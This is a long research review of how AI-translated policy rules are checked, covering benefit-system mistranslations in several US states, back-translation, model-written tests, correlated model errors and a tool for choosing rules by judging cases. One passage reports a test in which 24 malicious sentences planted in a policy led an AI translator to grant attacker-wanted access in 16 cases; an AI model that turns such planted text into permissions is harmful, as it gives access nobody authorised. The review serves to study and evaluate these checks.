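Having no author to question also seems to matter. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), which appears to draw on the same survey, respondents were more willing to review AI changes if someone had explained their purpose, tested them and taken responsibility for them. Otherwise reviewers have to do that work. Unclear ownership was a reason to pause a review for 29.3% of respondents when the change came from an AI, and for 14.6% when it came from a person.

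An organisation translating its own policy has the advantage of being able to ask what the policy meant. The AI may have no good reason for counting from the order date, but the head of customer service can say which date was intended. The reviewer still has to notice the question and feel responsible for asking it. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias.

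### Why few reversals can hide wrong permissions

A company could judge its reviews by the share of approved changes it later has to reverse. If its developers doubled their output with AI and that share stayed the same, the result would be mildly reassuring. If review had collapsed under the extra work, more obviously broken changes would probably have been approved, and the share would have risen.

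If the number of changes doubles and the same share is reversed, the number of reversals also doubles. More importantly for policies, someone has to notice a problem before they can reverse the change. Customers who are wrongly refused a refund complain, but if a hospital's translation drops the words "on their own ward", nurses can still see the records they need and have no reason to report the mistake.

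A made-up example shows how the number of reversals might barely change when reviewers become less careful. Suppose that 100 approved rules include two that are too restrictive and two that are too permissive. Complaints lead the company to reverse 80% of the restrictive ones but only 5% of the permissive ones, for an average of 1.7 reversals. If reviewers then became careless and approved four permissive rules instead of two, doubling the number of dangerous rules, the average would rise only to 1.8.

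Even when someone notices a mistake, they may correct it with a new change instead of reversing the old one, and a count of reversals would miss that too. To find out whether reviewers are letting more permissive rules through, the company would have to compare a random sample of approved rules with the written policy.

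## What happened when mistranslated rules went into service?

Some mistranslated rules stayed in service for about two years after a newspaper reported the problem. The best-documented cases come from US benefit programmes, where human programmers turned laws into software. Applicants who were refused benefits, their lawyers, journalists and auditors exposed many of the errors. Confirmed cases in which an AI translated the rules are much harder to find.

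A computer can make a wrong decision even when the rule was translated correctly, because the data may be wrong or the policy itself may be unlawful. To tell these cases from mistranslation, it helps to ask whether there was a written rule, how the running version differed from it, who reviewed that version, and who found the difference and when.

### Colorado's 900 wrong rules

In September 2004, Colorado launched a computer system to decide who could receive Medicaid, food stamps and other benefits. State programmers wrote the eligibility rules into tables, and a contractor called EDS built the engine that applied them. *Technological Due Process* (Citron, 2008) reports that programmers had put more than 900 incorrect rules into the system by April 2007. The count comes from the state's release notes, which recorded corrections to the tables, so it leaves out any wrong rule that nobody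 had noticed.

The notes make Colorado unusually good evidence, because the written law can be set beside what the system did.

| What the law required | What the system did | Error | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cover pregnant women under Medicaid | Refused women who were not "in an approved facility" | Too restrictive | February 2005 |
| Give food stamps to college students only if they worked the required 20 hours a week | Gave them to students who worked less | Too permissive | July 2005 |
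| Deduct child support from a household's income only if a court had ordered it | Deducted other child support too | Too permissive | September 2005 |
| Allow food stamps after a drug conviction, unless a court had found misuse of food stamps | Cut off people with past drug problems | Too restrictive | February 2007 |
| Cover patients with breast or cervical cancer without extra financial limits | Refused patients whose income or assets were above limits that no law authorised | Too restrictive | March 2007 |

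A consultant's review in 2005 partly blamed programmers who had misinterpreted the policy. EDS hadn't tested whether the rules in the system matched the law, and the state had piloted the system in a few counties for only 20 days.

Eligibility workers checked and finalised the computer's decisions, but Citron argues that automation bias made this check nearly worthless. Her evidence for this comes from general research on how people use automated systems, not from a test of Colorado's staff. However, her article also reports that workers entered fictitious data to get around the system's errors, and that officials published 5,943 pages of instructions for such workarounds. At least some staff therefore knew that the system was wrong, but they could correct only individual cases, not the rule. A workaround can also hide the error, because the applicant gets the right decision while the wrong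 rule stays in place.

The state corrected the cancer rule 22 months after the *Denver Post* reported the problem in May 2005. A company that measures only how quickly reviewers notice errors would miss the delay between noticing an error and correcting it.

Lawsuits and audits exposed more of the damage. State auditors found at least one error in 72% of the food-stamp applications and 41% of the Medicaid cases they sampled, though errors can have causes other than miscoded rules. The federal government, which pays for food stamps, sought repayment from Colorado for benefits the system had issued improperly, and an appeals board set the debt at about $10.9 million. The complaint about overpayment came from the government, since the households that received too much had little reason to object.

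Inspectors found similar errors in Texas, where an automated system granted benefits to people whose Social Security number, citizenship or residency nobody had verified. A 2007 audit ran six food stamp test cases, and the system got four wrong. Six cases are far too few to estimate an error rate, but they let the auditors find a serious problem without waiting for a complaint.

A rule can also fail before the software applies it. Florida law let relatives who were raising a child apply for certain benefits on the child's behalf. In 2005, the state's online application made people choose their status from a menu that had no option for these relatives. Eligibility workers couldn't override the menu, because the online form was the only way to apply. A lawsuit led the state to agree to fix the form. Someone who had reviewed only the eligibility rules would have missed the problem.

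### Michigan's false fraud findings

Michigan is a much weaker example of mistranslation, although the harm was severe. In October 2013, its unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, a system that handled claims without human oversight. *Automated Stategraft* (Kohl, 2024) reports that MiDAS had issued more than 60,000 findings of fraud by August 2015, 93% of them wrong. The state demanded that people repay their benefits plus a penalty of four times the amount, so someone who had received $10,000 could owe $50,000 before interest.

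Kohl, a law professor who represented some of the people accused, blames faulty programming, but she doesn't identify any line of code or rule that departed from a particular written law. The company that built the system, which had an obvious reason to defend it, said it was working as the state intended. If so, the main fault was the agency's decision to let software accuse people of fraud without a person checking, though the programming may have been wrong as well. Either way, the 93% measures how often the system made false accusations, not how often programmers mistranslated rules.

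MiDAS ran for nearly two years although, according to Kohl, the state knew what the system was doing. In the first year, the agency's penalty and interest fund grew from $3 million to more than $69 million, so the failing system could have looked successful to anyone who judged it by the money it recovered.

The people accused were often unable to appeal in time. MiDAS examined claims going back to 2007, and the agency sent many of its notices to old addresses. Anyone who didn't appeal within 30 days lost the right to have the facts heard, even if the notice had never arrived. Errors against people may therefore not come to light quickly, because those affected have to learn about the decision and someone has to be willing to hear their objection.

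### Tennessee's missing data

In 2019, Tennessee moved its Medicaid programme, TennCare, to an automated system called TEDS. Medicaid covers people who fit at least one of dozens of categories. Several categories protect people who used to receive Supplemental Security Income (SSI), a federal cash benefit for people on low incomes who are disabled or old. Under the "disabled adult children" category, the state ignores a person's Social Security income, but under the "Pickle" category, named after a legal amendment, it ignores only certain increases in that income.

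After a class action, the US District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee found in its *Memorandum Opinion* (2024) that TEDS had not consistently considered every category before ending people's coverage. The ruling describes individual cases in enough detail to separate several kinds of fault.

| Who was affected | What went wrong | Kind of fault |
|---|---|---|
| A child with spina bifida | A computer error ended her coverage when she should have moved to a transitional category | Possibly a miscoded rule |
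| A newborn | TEDS stored the family's home address but not their separate mailing address, so a notice went to the wrong place | Software fault outside the eligibility rules |
| A disabled man | The transfer of old records put him in the Pickle category, and TEDS then found his income too high for it | Wrong data |
| A mother and her five children | The transfer merged their records with those of another family, so they never received requests for information | Wrong data |
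| Another disabled man | A worker didn't find the marker for his category in its usual place and failed to look elsewhere | Worker's mistake |

In the disabled man's case, TEDS seems to have applied the Pickle income rule correctly to someone who belonged in another category. A reviewer who compared that rule with the law would have had no reason to reject it.

The same limitation applies to the most serious fault. TEDS relied on markers in a person's record to recognise that they might belong in certain categories. The state didn't properly load the markers for disabled adult children and for disabled widows and widowers until April 2023. Without the marker, the system could miss the category even if programmers had coded its rule perfectly, which would affect the person much as deleting the rule would. To find this fault, a reviewer would have to run a realistic record through the whole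 system, including the step that loads the data.

Tennessee made a similar distinction in its defense, arguing that TEDS was programmed to test every category and that the errors came from inaccurate data, workers or other defects. The court replied that TennCare was responsible for all of these. That settles who was legally responsible, but anyone repairing the system still needs to know what caused the errors.

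Some of the problems were in the policy itself. TennCare refused to hold a hearing unless an appeal raised what it called a "valid factual dispute", and the court found this unlawful. Better code would only have applied the unlawful policy more reliably. In another instance, staff rather than software departed from the written policy. Grusin and Edwards (2024) explain in *Case Explainer* that TennCare's written policy accepted "I never got the letter" as a good reason for a late appeal, but in practice the agency rejected such appeals. Their organisation helped to bring the case, though the court reached the same conclusion.

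One man's case illustrates how hard it was to get an error corrected. He received SSI, which should have qualified him automatically, but TennCare ended his coverage on 25 July 2019. He and his sister appealed by phone in August, and the agency closed the appeal because it was late. He applied again in October and was refused. On 10 October, a legal advocacy group wrote to the agency's top lawyer. The agency recognised its mistake the next day, 11 weeks after his coverage had ended.

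The agency had many signs that decisions were going wrong. Between March 2019 and October 2022, it received 88,604 timely appeals about ended or reassessed coverage and resolved 84% of them in the person's favour without a hearing. Some people may have won only because they sent in a missing document, so the 84% isn't a rate of coding errors. But an agency that reverses itself that often has good reason to sort the reversals by cause, and a miscoded rule should then show up as the same mistake in many files.

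The pandemic may have hidden some of the remaining faults. From March 2020 to April 2023, the government suspended annual renewals and most removals from Medicaid, so a fault that wrongly removed people would have produced few complaints.

### The system that "taught itself" the rules

In the Colorado and Tennessee cases, the software contained rules that someone could have compared with the law. This is much harder when a system learns from past decisions. During the pandemic, Wisconsin's unemployment agency worked with Google to clear a large backlog of claims. A senior official later said that the AI had "taught itself all of the eligibility rules" from four million earlier decisions, and that "it made no mistakes".

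*Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025) describes how the tool handled claims that were on hold because the agency couldn't immediately confirm that the person was eligible. The tool scored each claim by how likely staff were to approve it. It could then remove the hold, which granted benefits, or leave the claim for a person to examine. It removed 169,257 holds in about six months.

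The official's description is misleading. A model that predicts how staff will decide has learned a pattern in their decisions, which may not match the eligibility rules. If staff had regularly misapplied a rule, the model would probably have learned the same mistake. The agency's test couldn't have revealed this, because it compared the model's predictions with what staff had decided. Bae avoided this problem in his study of Korean company law by using records that his own reading of the law hadn't shaped.

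State auditors reported projected error rates of 5.5% to 26.8%, depending on the week. Ho and colleagues caution that it is unclear how these figures compare with the federal error rate for ordinary unemployment decisions, which is 29% to 33% but also counts procedural faults such as poor explanations. The tool may therefore have been no worse than the staff, but "no mistakes" is not a fair summary of the audit.

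The tool could only grant benefits or pass a claim to a person, so its own mistakes would mostly have been payments to people who didn't qualify, and few of them would have complained. The auditors criticised the agency for relying on its initial tests and not monitoring accuracy afterwards. The agency rejected their recommendation because it thought more work was necessary only after a significant change, such as a new law.

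The AI in Wisconsin's case was more like a new employee who learns the job by copying colleagues, without reading the manual. Nobody asked it to turn a written rule into an exact one, so the case isn't a mistranslation in the policy-as-code sense.

### AI-written permissions

There seems to be no well-documented case from 2025 or 2026 in which an organisation had an AI translate a written access policy, put a mistranslated version into service, and then published what went wrong. Many failures look similar from the outside, so it matters how they are classified.

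After an outage linked to Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, the company blamed misconfigured access controls. That explanation could mean several things.

| What might have happened | Would it be an AI mistranslation? |
|---|---|
| Nobody had written down what the tool was allowed to do | No, there was nothing to translate |
| The written policy allowed broad access, and the settings matched it | No, the policy was the problem |
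| The policy required narrow access, and a person chose the wrong settings | No, but it would be a human mistranslation |
| The policy required narrow access, and an AI turned it into broad permissions | Yes |

The word "misconfigured" suggests that the settings weren't what somebody wanted, which makes the second row less likely. It doesn't show that a written policy existed or that an AI wrote the settings. Amazon sells Kiro, so it has an interest in explanations that don't blame the AI. The outage is evidence that excessive permissions are dangerous, but showing that an AI mistranslated a policy would require the policy, the settings and a record of who or what produced them.

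The same questions apply to a database that exposes private records. Suppose an AI builds an online shop in which any logged-in customer can read everyone's orders. If the developer asked only for "a page that lists orders", the AI left out an obvious protection, but it didn't mistranslate a written access rule. If the request said that customers may see only their own orders, the result is intent drift. If a news report about the leak leaves out the request, readers can't tell which happened.

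Chatbots have produced clearer examples of AI misstating written rules. In a test, Ho and colleagues told Indiana's unemployment claims chatbot that they had earned $7,000 in the relevant period, including $3,000 in one quarter. The chatbot misstated the earnings requirements and told them they met the first two. New York City's chatbot wrongly told landlords they could reject tenants who pay with federal housing vouchers.

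In both cases, the AI's version of a written rule differed from the original. But the chatbots were giving advice, not deciding claims or enforcing permissions, so a person could still have checked the official rule or received a correct decision later. The examples show that AI can misstate public rules in a live service, but we can't use them to estimate how often AI-written access rules are wrong, especially since the researchers chose questions to probe the chatbot's weaknesses.

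Wrong advice can also be harder to detect than a wrong refusal. If a chatbot wrongly convinces someone that they don't qualify, they may never apply, so the agency has no refusal on file and there is nothing to appeal.

### Why so few cases are public

Few AI cases have been confirmed, but that is weak evidence that such cases are rare. Benefit agencies have to notify people and allow appeals, and a lawsuit can force them to reveal how their software works. The Tennessee ruling, for example, runs to 116 pages. A company that gives its staff too much access often has no similar duty to explain the mistake publicly.

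People rarely complain about having too much access, so the company might find out only through an audit, a leak or an attack. Even a reported error may leave no record, because an administrator who hears that an employee can't open a file may grant access within minutes without asking why the rule was wrong.

The benefit cases suggest who is likely to discover each kind of error:

| Who found errors | What they were well placed to notice | What they could miss |
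|---|---|---|
| People who were refused, and their lawyers | Wrong refusals | Wrong approvals, and refusals that nobody told them about |
| Staff handling cases | Results that looked wrong to someone who knew the policy | Errors that looked normal, and the number of people affected |
| Whoever was paying | Overpayments | People who received too little |
| Auditors and researchers with test cases | Errors in either direction | Errors that their chosen cases didn't touch |

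Even people who found an error often couldn't identify its cause. Citron notes that Coloradans couldn't easily tell whether the system had applied a wrong rule or had the wrong facts about them. One family received 71 conflicting notices about Medicaid in six months. Tennessee's notices cited a 95-page collection of rules without naming the one that applied. Someone who gets a notice like that can say the result is wrong but will struggle to report that a condition was mistranslated.

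When AI is involved, investigators must also work out who wrote the rule. Bodkin and colleagues found, in a study of code on GitHub, that many AI tools leave no trace in what they produce. An investigator might correctly report a "misconfiguration" and never learn that it came from a faulty translation.

The old cases are a better guide to how errors are discovered than to what causes them. Citron thinks programmers often lacked knowledge of the policy and were tempted to simplify it. Her example is a rule limiting unemployed adults without children to three months of food stamps, with six exceptions that refer to further exceptions. A current AI model can read all the exceptions in seconds and might omit fewer than a hurried programmer. But once a wrong rule is running, a customer or employee sees the same result whoever wrote it, and has the same reasons to complain or stay silent.

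If an organisation keeps together the written policy, the generated rule, and the names of the tool and the person who approved the rule, an investigator could check whether a reported wrong decision came from a fault in the policy, the translation or the data. Rules that are too permissive may never prompt a report, so someone also has to ask the policy's owner about a sample of granted requests.

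## Which changes can automatic checks find before a person looks?

Automatic checks can find most mistranslated rules, but even a good one can miss a dropped condition, an error that often gives people too much access. In the most relevant test, a program translated each rule back into English and compared it with the source sentence. It flagged 26 of 31 wrong translations and sent only about a tenth of all sentences to a person. Checks that look only at a rule's form need fewer resources, but they pass many rules that are well-formed but wrong. Most of the evidence comes from public requirements documents, programming exercises and software projects, so the rates may differ for a company's own policies.

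### Checks of form

Text2NGAC, the earlier system from the NGAC-IR team, runs five checks on the network of users, resources and permissions that it builds. They test whether every policy sentence has a counterpart in the network, every link joins the right kinds of things, no rule both permits and forbids the same access, every duty has a trigger and a response, and nothing appears twice.

Habib and colleagues tested these checks by planting errors in correct networks. The checks caught 915 of 918 errors of the kinds the team had designed them to catch. But they caught only 11 of 120 (9.2%) planted errors that imitated a mistake the system had really made, naming a broader resource than the sentence does.

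A rule that lets a clerk open a patient's whole record instead of just the ID number still connects a role to a resource, links to its source sentence, and contradicts nothing. A test of whether the clerk can see the ID number also passes, because the number is in the record.

The 9.2% applies only to that kind of error. Habib and colleagues also grouped the planted errors by the harm they would do:

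| Effect of the planted error | Example | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Too restrictive | A permission disappears | 593 of 597 (99.3%) |
| Too permissive, with a visible fault | A new permission has no source sentence | 438 of 438 (100%) |
| Too permissive, but plausible | Access to an ID number becomes access to the whole record | 69 of 183 (37.7%) |

The high rates probably overstate how well the checks catch real misreadings. The researchers planted the errors in networks that had already passed the checks, but a real misreading can affect both the network and the tests that a model writes for it.

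The checks did much worse on Text2NGAC's real output. They passed its networks for three of four documents, but the team later marked the output for faithfulness and found all 70 errors in those three. The checks rejected only the network for the university registration system. One of its rules let students register for courses, and another forbade it after registration had closed. The format couldn't record the time limit, so the rules appeared to conflict. The warning was useful because the ban would otherwise have applied all year.

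A simple check can work well once a team knows which mistake to look for. One such check flags a permission if its sentence names something more specific than the rule does. It caught 114 of the 120 errors that the other checks had mostly missed, and wrongly flagged between 2.3% and 5.3% of the correct permissions.

### Tests written by the same model

Tests can catch errors that a check of form can't. In *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases*, Cunha and Macedo (2025) had GPT-5 write tests from plain-language requirements and tried them on wrong specifications that people had written. The tests caught many of the wrong specifications.

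One requirement was that only students can be enrolled in courses. GPT-5 wrote two tests for it. A correct specification should accept an enrolled student and reject an enrolled professor who isn't a student. The most common wrong specification from the researchers' own students was that no professor may be enrolled. It passes both tests, but it wrongly bars a professor who is also a student and admits someone who is neither. Two more tests would reveal these errors, but someone would have to think of them.

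As with the Prose2Policy tests, a model that misreads the policy can repeat the mistake in its tests. If it counts the refund window from the order date instead of the delivery date, its test will treat a refusal 35 days after ordering as correct, even if delivery was only 25 days ago, and the faulty code will pass.

When a model writes both a program and its tests, the same mistake can appear in both. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) examined engineering programs that had failed an outside benchmark and found that 71 of them (28.5%) shared a mistake or an unchecked assumption with the model's own reference calculations. In one case, Kimi K3 misinterpreted a property of a material in both its program and the expected results. The program passed the model's tests but failed four of the five benchmark checks. *TDD-Agent* (2026), which had models write tests and code together,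 found that most of the failed programs had passed the model's own tests.

Tests can also reject good code. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) had four models write sets of tests from a specification alone. It then ran each set on a correct program written by a person and on wrong attempts by the model that wrote the tests.

| Model that wrote the tests | Wrong programs rejected | Correct programs accepted |
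|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 13.0% | 55.9% |
| GPT-5.6 | 50.8% | 30.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 68.5% | 35.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | 83.5% | 42.2% |

The rejection rates for wrong programs are imprecise because they come from only 7 to 20 software projects per model. Fable 5's rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 29%. But all four models' tests would raise a lot of false alarms.

*Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) argues that having a second model write the tests helps only if that model doesn't pick up the first one's interpretation from its code, explanations or tests. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* (2026) supports this concern, because a model given faulty code may treat the fault as intended and write a test that requires it. The second model should therefore work from the written policy alone.

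When a second model writes the tests, its ability may matter more than its independence. In *Accepted but Wrong* (2026), models repaired programs after an outside service had changed, and repairs were accepted if they passed tests. Tests from the model that had made the repair let through 16.1% of the wrong repairs on average, and tests from other models let through 18.7%. Having a weak second model write the tests may therefore be no better than having the first model test its own work.

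### Turning the rule back into English

Back-translation starts with the finished rule and checks whether the source sentence supports it. In NGAC-IR, it has four steps. First, five fixed checks look for signs of a misreading, such as a source sentence that contains "may" or "must" when its translation records only that one thing is part of another. Software then uses a template to write each rule, including any conditions, as an English sentence. Next, a language model compares that sentence with the source sentence, decides whether the source states the rule, and gives a one-line reason. It uses the two sentences before the source sentence to work out what words such as "he" refer to. Finally, the program flags anything that failed, and a person accepts or corrects it.

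Habib and colleagues ran this check on all 714 of NGAC-IR's translated sentences. It flagged 75 (10.5%), of which 26 (about a third) were errors, 24 had minor problems, and 25 were correct. The 639 unflagged sentences contained the other five errors, or about one in 128, compared with one in 23 across all 714.

By the earlier estimate, a person reading all 714 sentences would catch about 15 of the errors and wrongly reject 178 sentences. The automatic check caught 26 errors and wrongly flagged 49 sentences. The tasks were different, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests the check could save reviewers a lot of work.

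The check was much worse at finding minor problems, including names that are too general, and flagged only 24 of 133.

It also missed most of the dropped conditions:

| Error in the translation | Errors | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Permission or duty recorded only as "part of" something | 18 | 17 |
| Wrong trigger for a duty | 7 | 7 |
| Condition lost | 4 | 1 |
| Wrong object | 1 | 0 |
| Empty source sentence | 1 | 1 |

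The direction of the comparison may explain this. Suppose the policy lets nurses read the records of patients on their own ward, but the translation drops the ward condition, leaving the rule "Nurses may read patient records". The judge has to decide whether the source states this rule, and nearly all of the rule's words appear in the source. The judge would be more likely to notice the missing condition if it also had to check that every condition in the source sentence appears in the rule.

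If the translation leaves out a permission, there may be no rule to write back. The fixed checks cover some of these cases. One looks for phrases such as "is presented with" and flagged 11 sentences, 10 of which were errors. That check suits the wording of these documents, so an organisation that words its policies differently would need different checks.

The researchers also planted 650 errors, including wrong actors, wrong actions and permissions swapped with bans. The judge caught 94.6% of them, but none of the 650 was a dropped condition, so the result doesn't show whether the judge can find dropped conditions.

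The same model had translated the sentences and judged the results, so the researchers repeated the check with a judge from another model family. The second judge flagged 73 sentences and found 24 of the 31 errors. Together, the two judges missed four errors, only one fewer than the original judge alone. Both runs used the same fixed checks, which explains part of the overlap.

### Translating the same text more than once

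Another approach is to translate the same text several times and compare the results. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* describes Automated Reasoning checks, an Amazon service that checks a chatbot's answers against a company's policy. The service first turns the policy document into logical rules. When the chatbot answers a question, three language models separately translate the question and answer into logic, and a solver tests whether all three translations support the same claim. If they do, the solver tests whether the claim follows from the policy's rules, and the service approves the answer only if it does.

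Amazon reports over 99% "soundness", which it unusually defines as the share of all decisions that were not wrong approvals. In the main test, the service wrongly approved 10 answers in 1,689 decisions, which gives 99.4%, but a service that never approved anything would score 100%.

| | One translation | Three that must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers approved, out of 558 | 27 | 10 |
| Correct answers approved, out of 1,131 | 317 | 169 |

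Requiring agreement prevented 17 wrong approvals but also 148 correct ones. That may be worthwhile for a bank's chatbot, since an unapproved answer can go back for revision or to a member of staff. But 10 of the 179 answers the service approved (5.6%) were wrong, so an approval is less certain than a reader might assume from "over 99%".

The three models also translate only the chatbot's answer, not the policy. If the policy's translation has lost a condition, the models can agree on the answer's translation and the solver will still test it against the wrong rule. The test used policy translations that nobody had corrected, so such errors could have caused some of the wrong approvals. But the 99.4% isn't the share of policy rules that the service translated faithfully.

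The solver can still expose some mistakes in the policy's translation. Ryanair's refund policy begins by refusing refunds to people who didn't travel on a flight that operated, but a later section makes exceptions, including for passengers who were denied boarding. The service turned both into rules without connecting them. When someone asked about a passenger denied boarding, the solver found a contradiction and identified the two rules that caused it.

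After people worked on this policy for several hours, the service approved 20 of the 44 correct answers, up from 11. It approved none of the 18 wrong answers, down from two. The test was small, and the people had used some of its questions while making corrections.

Comparing translations of the policy itself would address the problem more directly, but it works only if the translators make different mistakes. Suppose two models each mistranslate 40 of 1,000 rules. If their errors were independent, the second model would be wrong on only one or two of the 40 rules the first got wrong, and a comparison would reveal nearly all of the first model's errors. If the second model repeated half of the first model's mistakes, the comparison would miss 20 of them.

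Language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that pairs of models often chose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, especially if both models were accurate or came from the same company. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority answer was right for 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Translating a rule allows more kinds of error than answering a multiple-choice question, so identical errors are probably less common.

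Dai and colleagues give an example in which a majority vote would choose a wrong specification. The task was to find the last place in a list where a number is smaller than the one before it, or return −1 if there is no such place. A model wrote 30 specifications, of which only five were correct. The largest group, with eight, would have won the vote, but its specifications were too permissive because they also accepted −1 when the list did contain such a place.

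To address this, they make the model write the specification in two specially built languages. The model first writes ten ordinary versions. Software cuts these into pieces that become the vocabulary of both languages, choosing the cuts so that each version has a different structure in each language. The model then writes the specification ten times in each language, and a solver keeps only those it can prove equivalent to one in the other language. This is a little like asking someone to describe the same purchase on two forms whose questions are arranged so differently that they can't copy their answers across line by line.

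The researchers compared this with a majority vote and with a round trip. In a round trip, a model turns a specification into English and back, and a solver checks whether the meaning has changed. They used three model set-ups and two sets of programming exercises, HumanEval+ and the harder LiveCodeBench. They counted a specification as correct if it accepted the right results in their tests and rejected every faulty program.

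| Method | Accepted specifications that were correct, HumanEval+ | Same, LiveCodeBench | Exercises with an accepted specification, HumanEval+ | Same, LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 36–63% | 26–58% | 73% | 49% |
| Round trip | 24–71% | 11–41% | 65% | 52% |
| Paired languages | 44–69% | 50–64% | 30% | 9% |

The paired languages raised the share of accepted specifications that were correct by an average of 12.0% on HumanEval+ and 42.9% on LiveCodeBench, compared with the best alternative for each set-up. These gains are relative, so a rise from 50% to 56% would count as 12%. Between 31% and 56% of the accepted specifications were still wrong, and most exercises ended with nothing accepted.

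The new languages reduced shared errors only modestly. When two ordinary specifications for a HumanEval+ exercise were both wrong, they were wrong in the same way 25% of the time. When one specification came from each new language, the rate was 22%. On LiveCodeBench, the rate fell from 10% to 6%.

The exercises involved lists and numbers rather than job roles and exceptions, and the models were small or fast. A larger model translating a simple access rule should do better. But the vote shows why it isn't safe to approve a translation just because several attempts agree.

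### AI code reviewers

A company could also ask an AI reviewer to read the generated code. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such reviewers find bugs. The researchers took 1,000 past changes to open-source projects, each with a bug that people later confirmed, and didn't tell the AI that a bug was there. The best reviewer, based on Claude Opus 5, named the bug in its top five comments 71.9% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier, did so 47.7% of the time.

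The reviewers' performance dropped by up to 25.5% on 800 changes from one large company's private code. Fewer of these bugs were visible in the changed lines alone, and more required knowledge of the project to find. Policy translations can have the same problem. An AI might need facts that the code may not contain, such as that the company has no "employment_type" field or that "manager" excludes shift managers.

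Across the six strongest models, 95.6% of reviews opened the file containing the bug and 80.2% commented on that file, but only 56.2% identified the bug. In one case, every model approved a faulty condition because a comment in the code and the description of the change both stated what the condition was supposed to do. Generated policy code often has comments too, so an AI reviewer might trust a comment such as "refund window: 30 days from delivery" and overlook that the line below it counts from the order date. Removing the comments before the review would be an easy precaution, though the study didn't test it.

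Yang and colleagues calculate that people and the best AI reviewer together would catch 82.1% of the bugs, assuming each finds as much as they would alone. A real team might catch less, because developers in the experiment by Tufano and colleagues who started from an AI's review concentrated on the places it had named. The benchmark also has no bug-free changes, so it doesn't measure false alarms. The best AI reviewer made about six comments on each change, and the known bug counted as caught if just one of them matched it.

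### When every check agrees

Several models can interpret a policy the same way and still miss what its author meant. Three models might all exempt refunds with a manager's approval from the shop's 30-day limit, although the author meant the limit to cover them. Tests based on that reading would pass, and the coded rule would match its source sentence when translated back into English.

Disagreement between specifications can reveal that a text is unclear. One of Dai and colleagues' exercises asks whether a word, or any rotation of its letters, appears inside another word, but doesn't say what to do if the word to be rotated is empty. Eight of ten specifications in one of the paired languages gave one answer, and all ten in the other gave the opposite. The solver could show that the two readings differ, but only the person who set the exercise could choose between them. If both languages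 had favoured the same reading, the ambiguity would have gone unnoticed.

A check against the text also can't detect a sentence that doesn't belong in the policy, because a faithful translation of that sentence will pass. Habib and colleagues added 24 malicious sentences to the conference document, some of which granted access that nobody should have. For 16 of them, Text2NGAC produced the permission the attacker wanted.

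When a check flags a real error, a reviewer still has to recognise it. If reviewers corrected all 26 of the errors that NGAC-IR's check flagged, five would remain in the 714 sentences. Assuming errors are independent, about 87% of 20-rule policies would be error-free, up from 42% without review. If reviewers recognised only 49% of the flagged errors, as in Kaufman and Murali's experiment, about 18 errors would remain and about 60% of policies would be error-free. That is close to the 62% estimated earlier for a person who reads all 714 translations unaided, but this reviewer would read only 75 of them. Reviewers might do better than 49% because each flag from the judge comes with a reason. In a test on planted errors, 81% of the reasons for correct flags named both the wrong resource and the right one.

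## What should a reviewer be shown instead of code?

People seem to review a translated rule better when they judge concrete cases than when they read code. In the experiments closest to policy review, people who chose an access-control policy from a list of candidates picked the right one 40% to 46% of the time. When others decided whether particular requests should be allowed, and software chose a policy from their answers, the policy was right 60% to 70% of the time. The evidence for plain-language explanations is weaker, and an incomplete explanation may do harm. Participants in these studies judged descriptions that someone else had written, so policy owners might do better or worse with their own rules.

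### Choosing a rule by judging cases

Prasad, Austen and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*, describe a tool called PICK, which lets someone choose between several translations without reading any of them. It works in six steps:

1. One or more language models write several candidate translations of the same text, usually about four.
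2. Software groups together any candidates that permit exactly the same requests.
3. It looks for requests that some candidates permit and others deny. If two candidates permit the sets *A* and *B*, such a request comes from *A* \ *B* or *B* \ *A*.
4. The person sees two requests at a time and accepts or rejects each one, or marks it "unsure".
5. When the person accepts a request, every candidate that permits it gets an upvote and every candidate that denies it gets a downvote. When the person rejects a request, every candidate that permits it gets a downvote, and the others get nothing.
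6. Two downvotes eliminate a candidate. The process continues until one candidate with at least one upvote is left, or none is.

Suppose a model translates the shop's refund policy in four ways:

```
A:  permit if  the item is not final-sale
               and days since delivery <= 30
               and (amount <= 200 or a manager approved)

B:  permit if  (days since order <= 30 and amount < 200)
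               or a manager approved

C:  permit if  the item is not final-sale
               and ((days since delivery <= 30 and amount <= 200)
                    or a manager approved)

D:  permit if  days since delivery <= 30
               and (amount <= 200 or a manager approved)
```

Candidate A is what the policy's author meant, and B is the faulty translation from the earlier example. C lets a manager's approval override the time limit, and D leaves out the final-sale rule. The head of customer service sees only the requests:

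| Round | Request | Permitted by | Answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500, approved by a manager, 90 days after delivery | B, C | reject | |
| 1 | $50 final-sale item, 7 days after delivery, 12 after ordering | B, D | reject | B eliminated |
| 2 | $300 final-sale item, approved by a manager, 10 days after delivery | B, D | reject | D eliminated |
| 2 | $100, approved by a manager, 45 days after delivery | B, C | reject | C eliminated |
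| 3 | $500, approved by a manager, 10 days after delivery | A, B, C, D | accept | A chosen |

After the second round only A is left, but the head of service hasn't accepted anything yet. A rule that refused every refund would also be consistent with those four rejections, so PICK gives no upvotes for rejections and requires at least one acceptance.

If the model had written only B, C and D, the same four answers would have eliminated all three. That is useful because the shop learns, before putting a translation into service, that none of them fits. All the candidates may also be eliminated because the person made a mistake or answered inconsistently. The person can then change an answer or reword the policy, and PICK applies the earlier answers to the new candidates.

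### What the experiments found

Prasad and colleagues recruited 50 people through an online platform for each condition of their access-control experiment. All had programming experience and some familiarity with Boolean logic, which combines conditions with "and", "or" and "not". The three policies were small, and one covered who may view and assign student grades.

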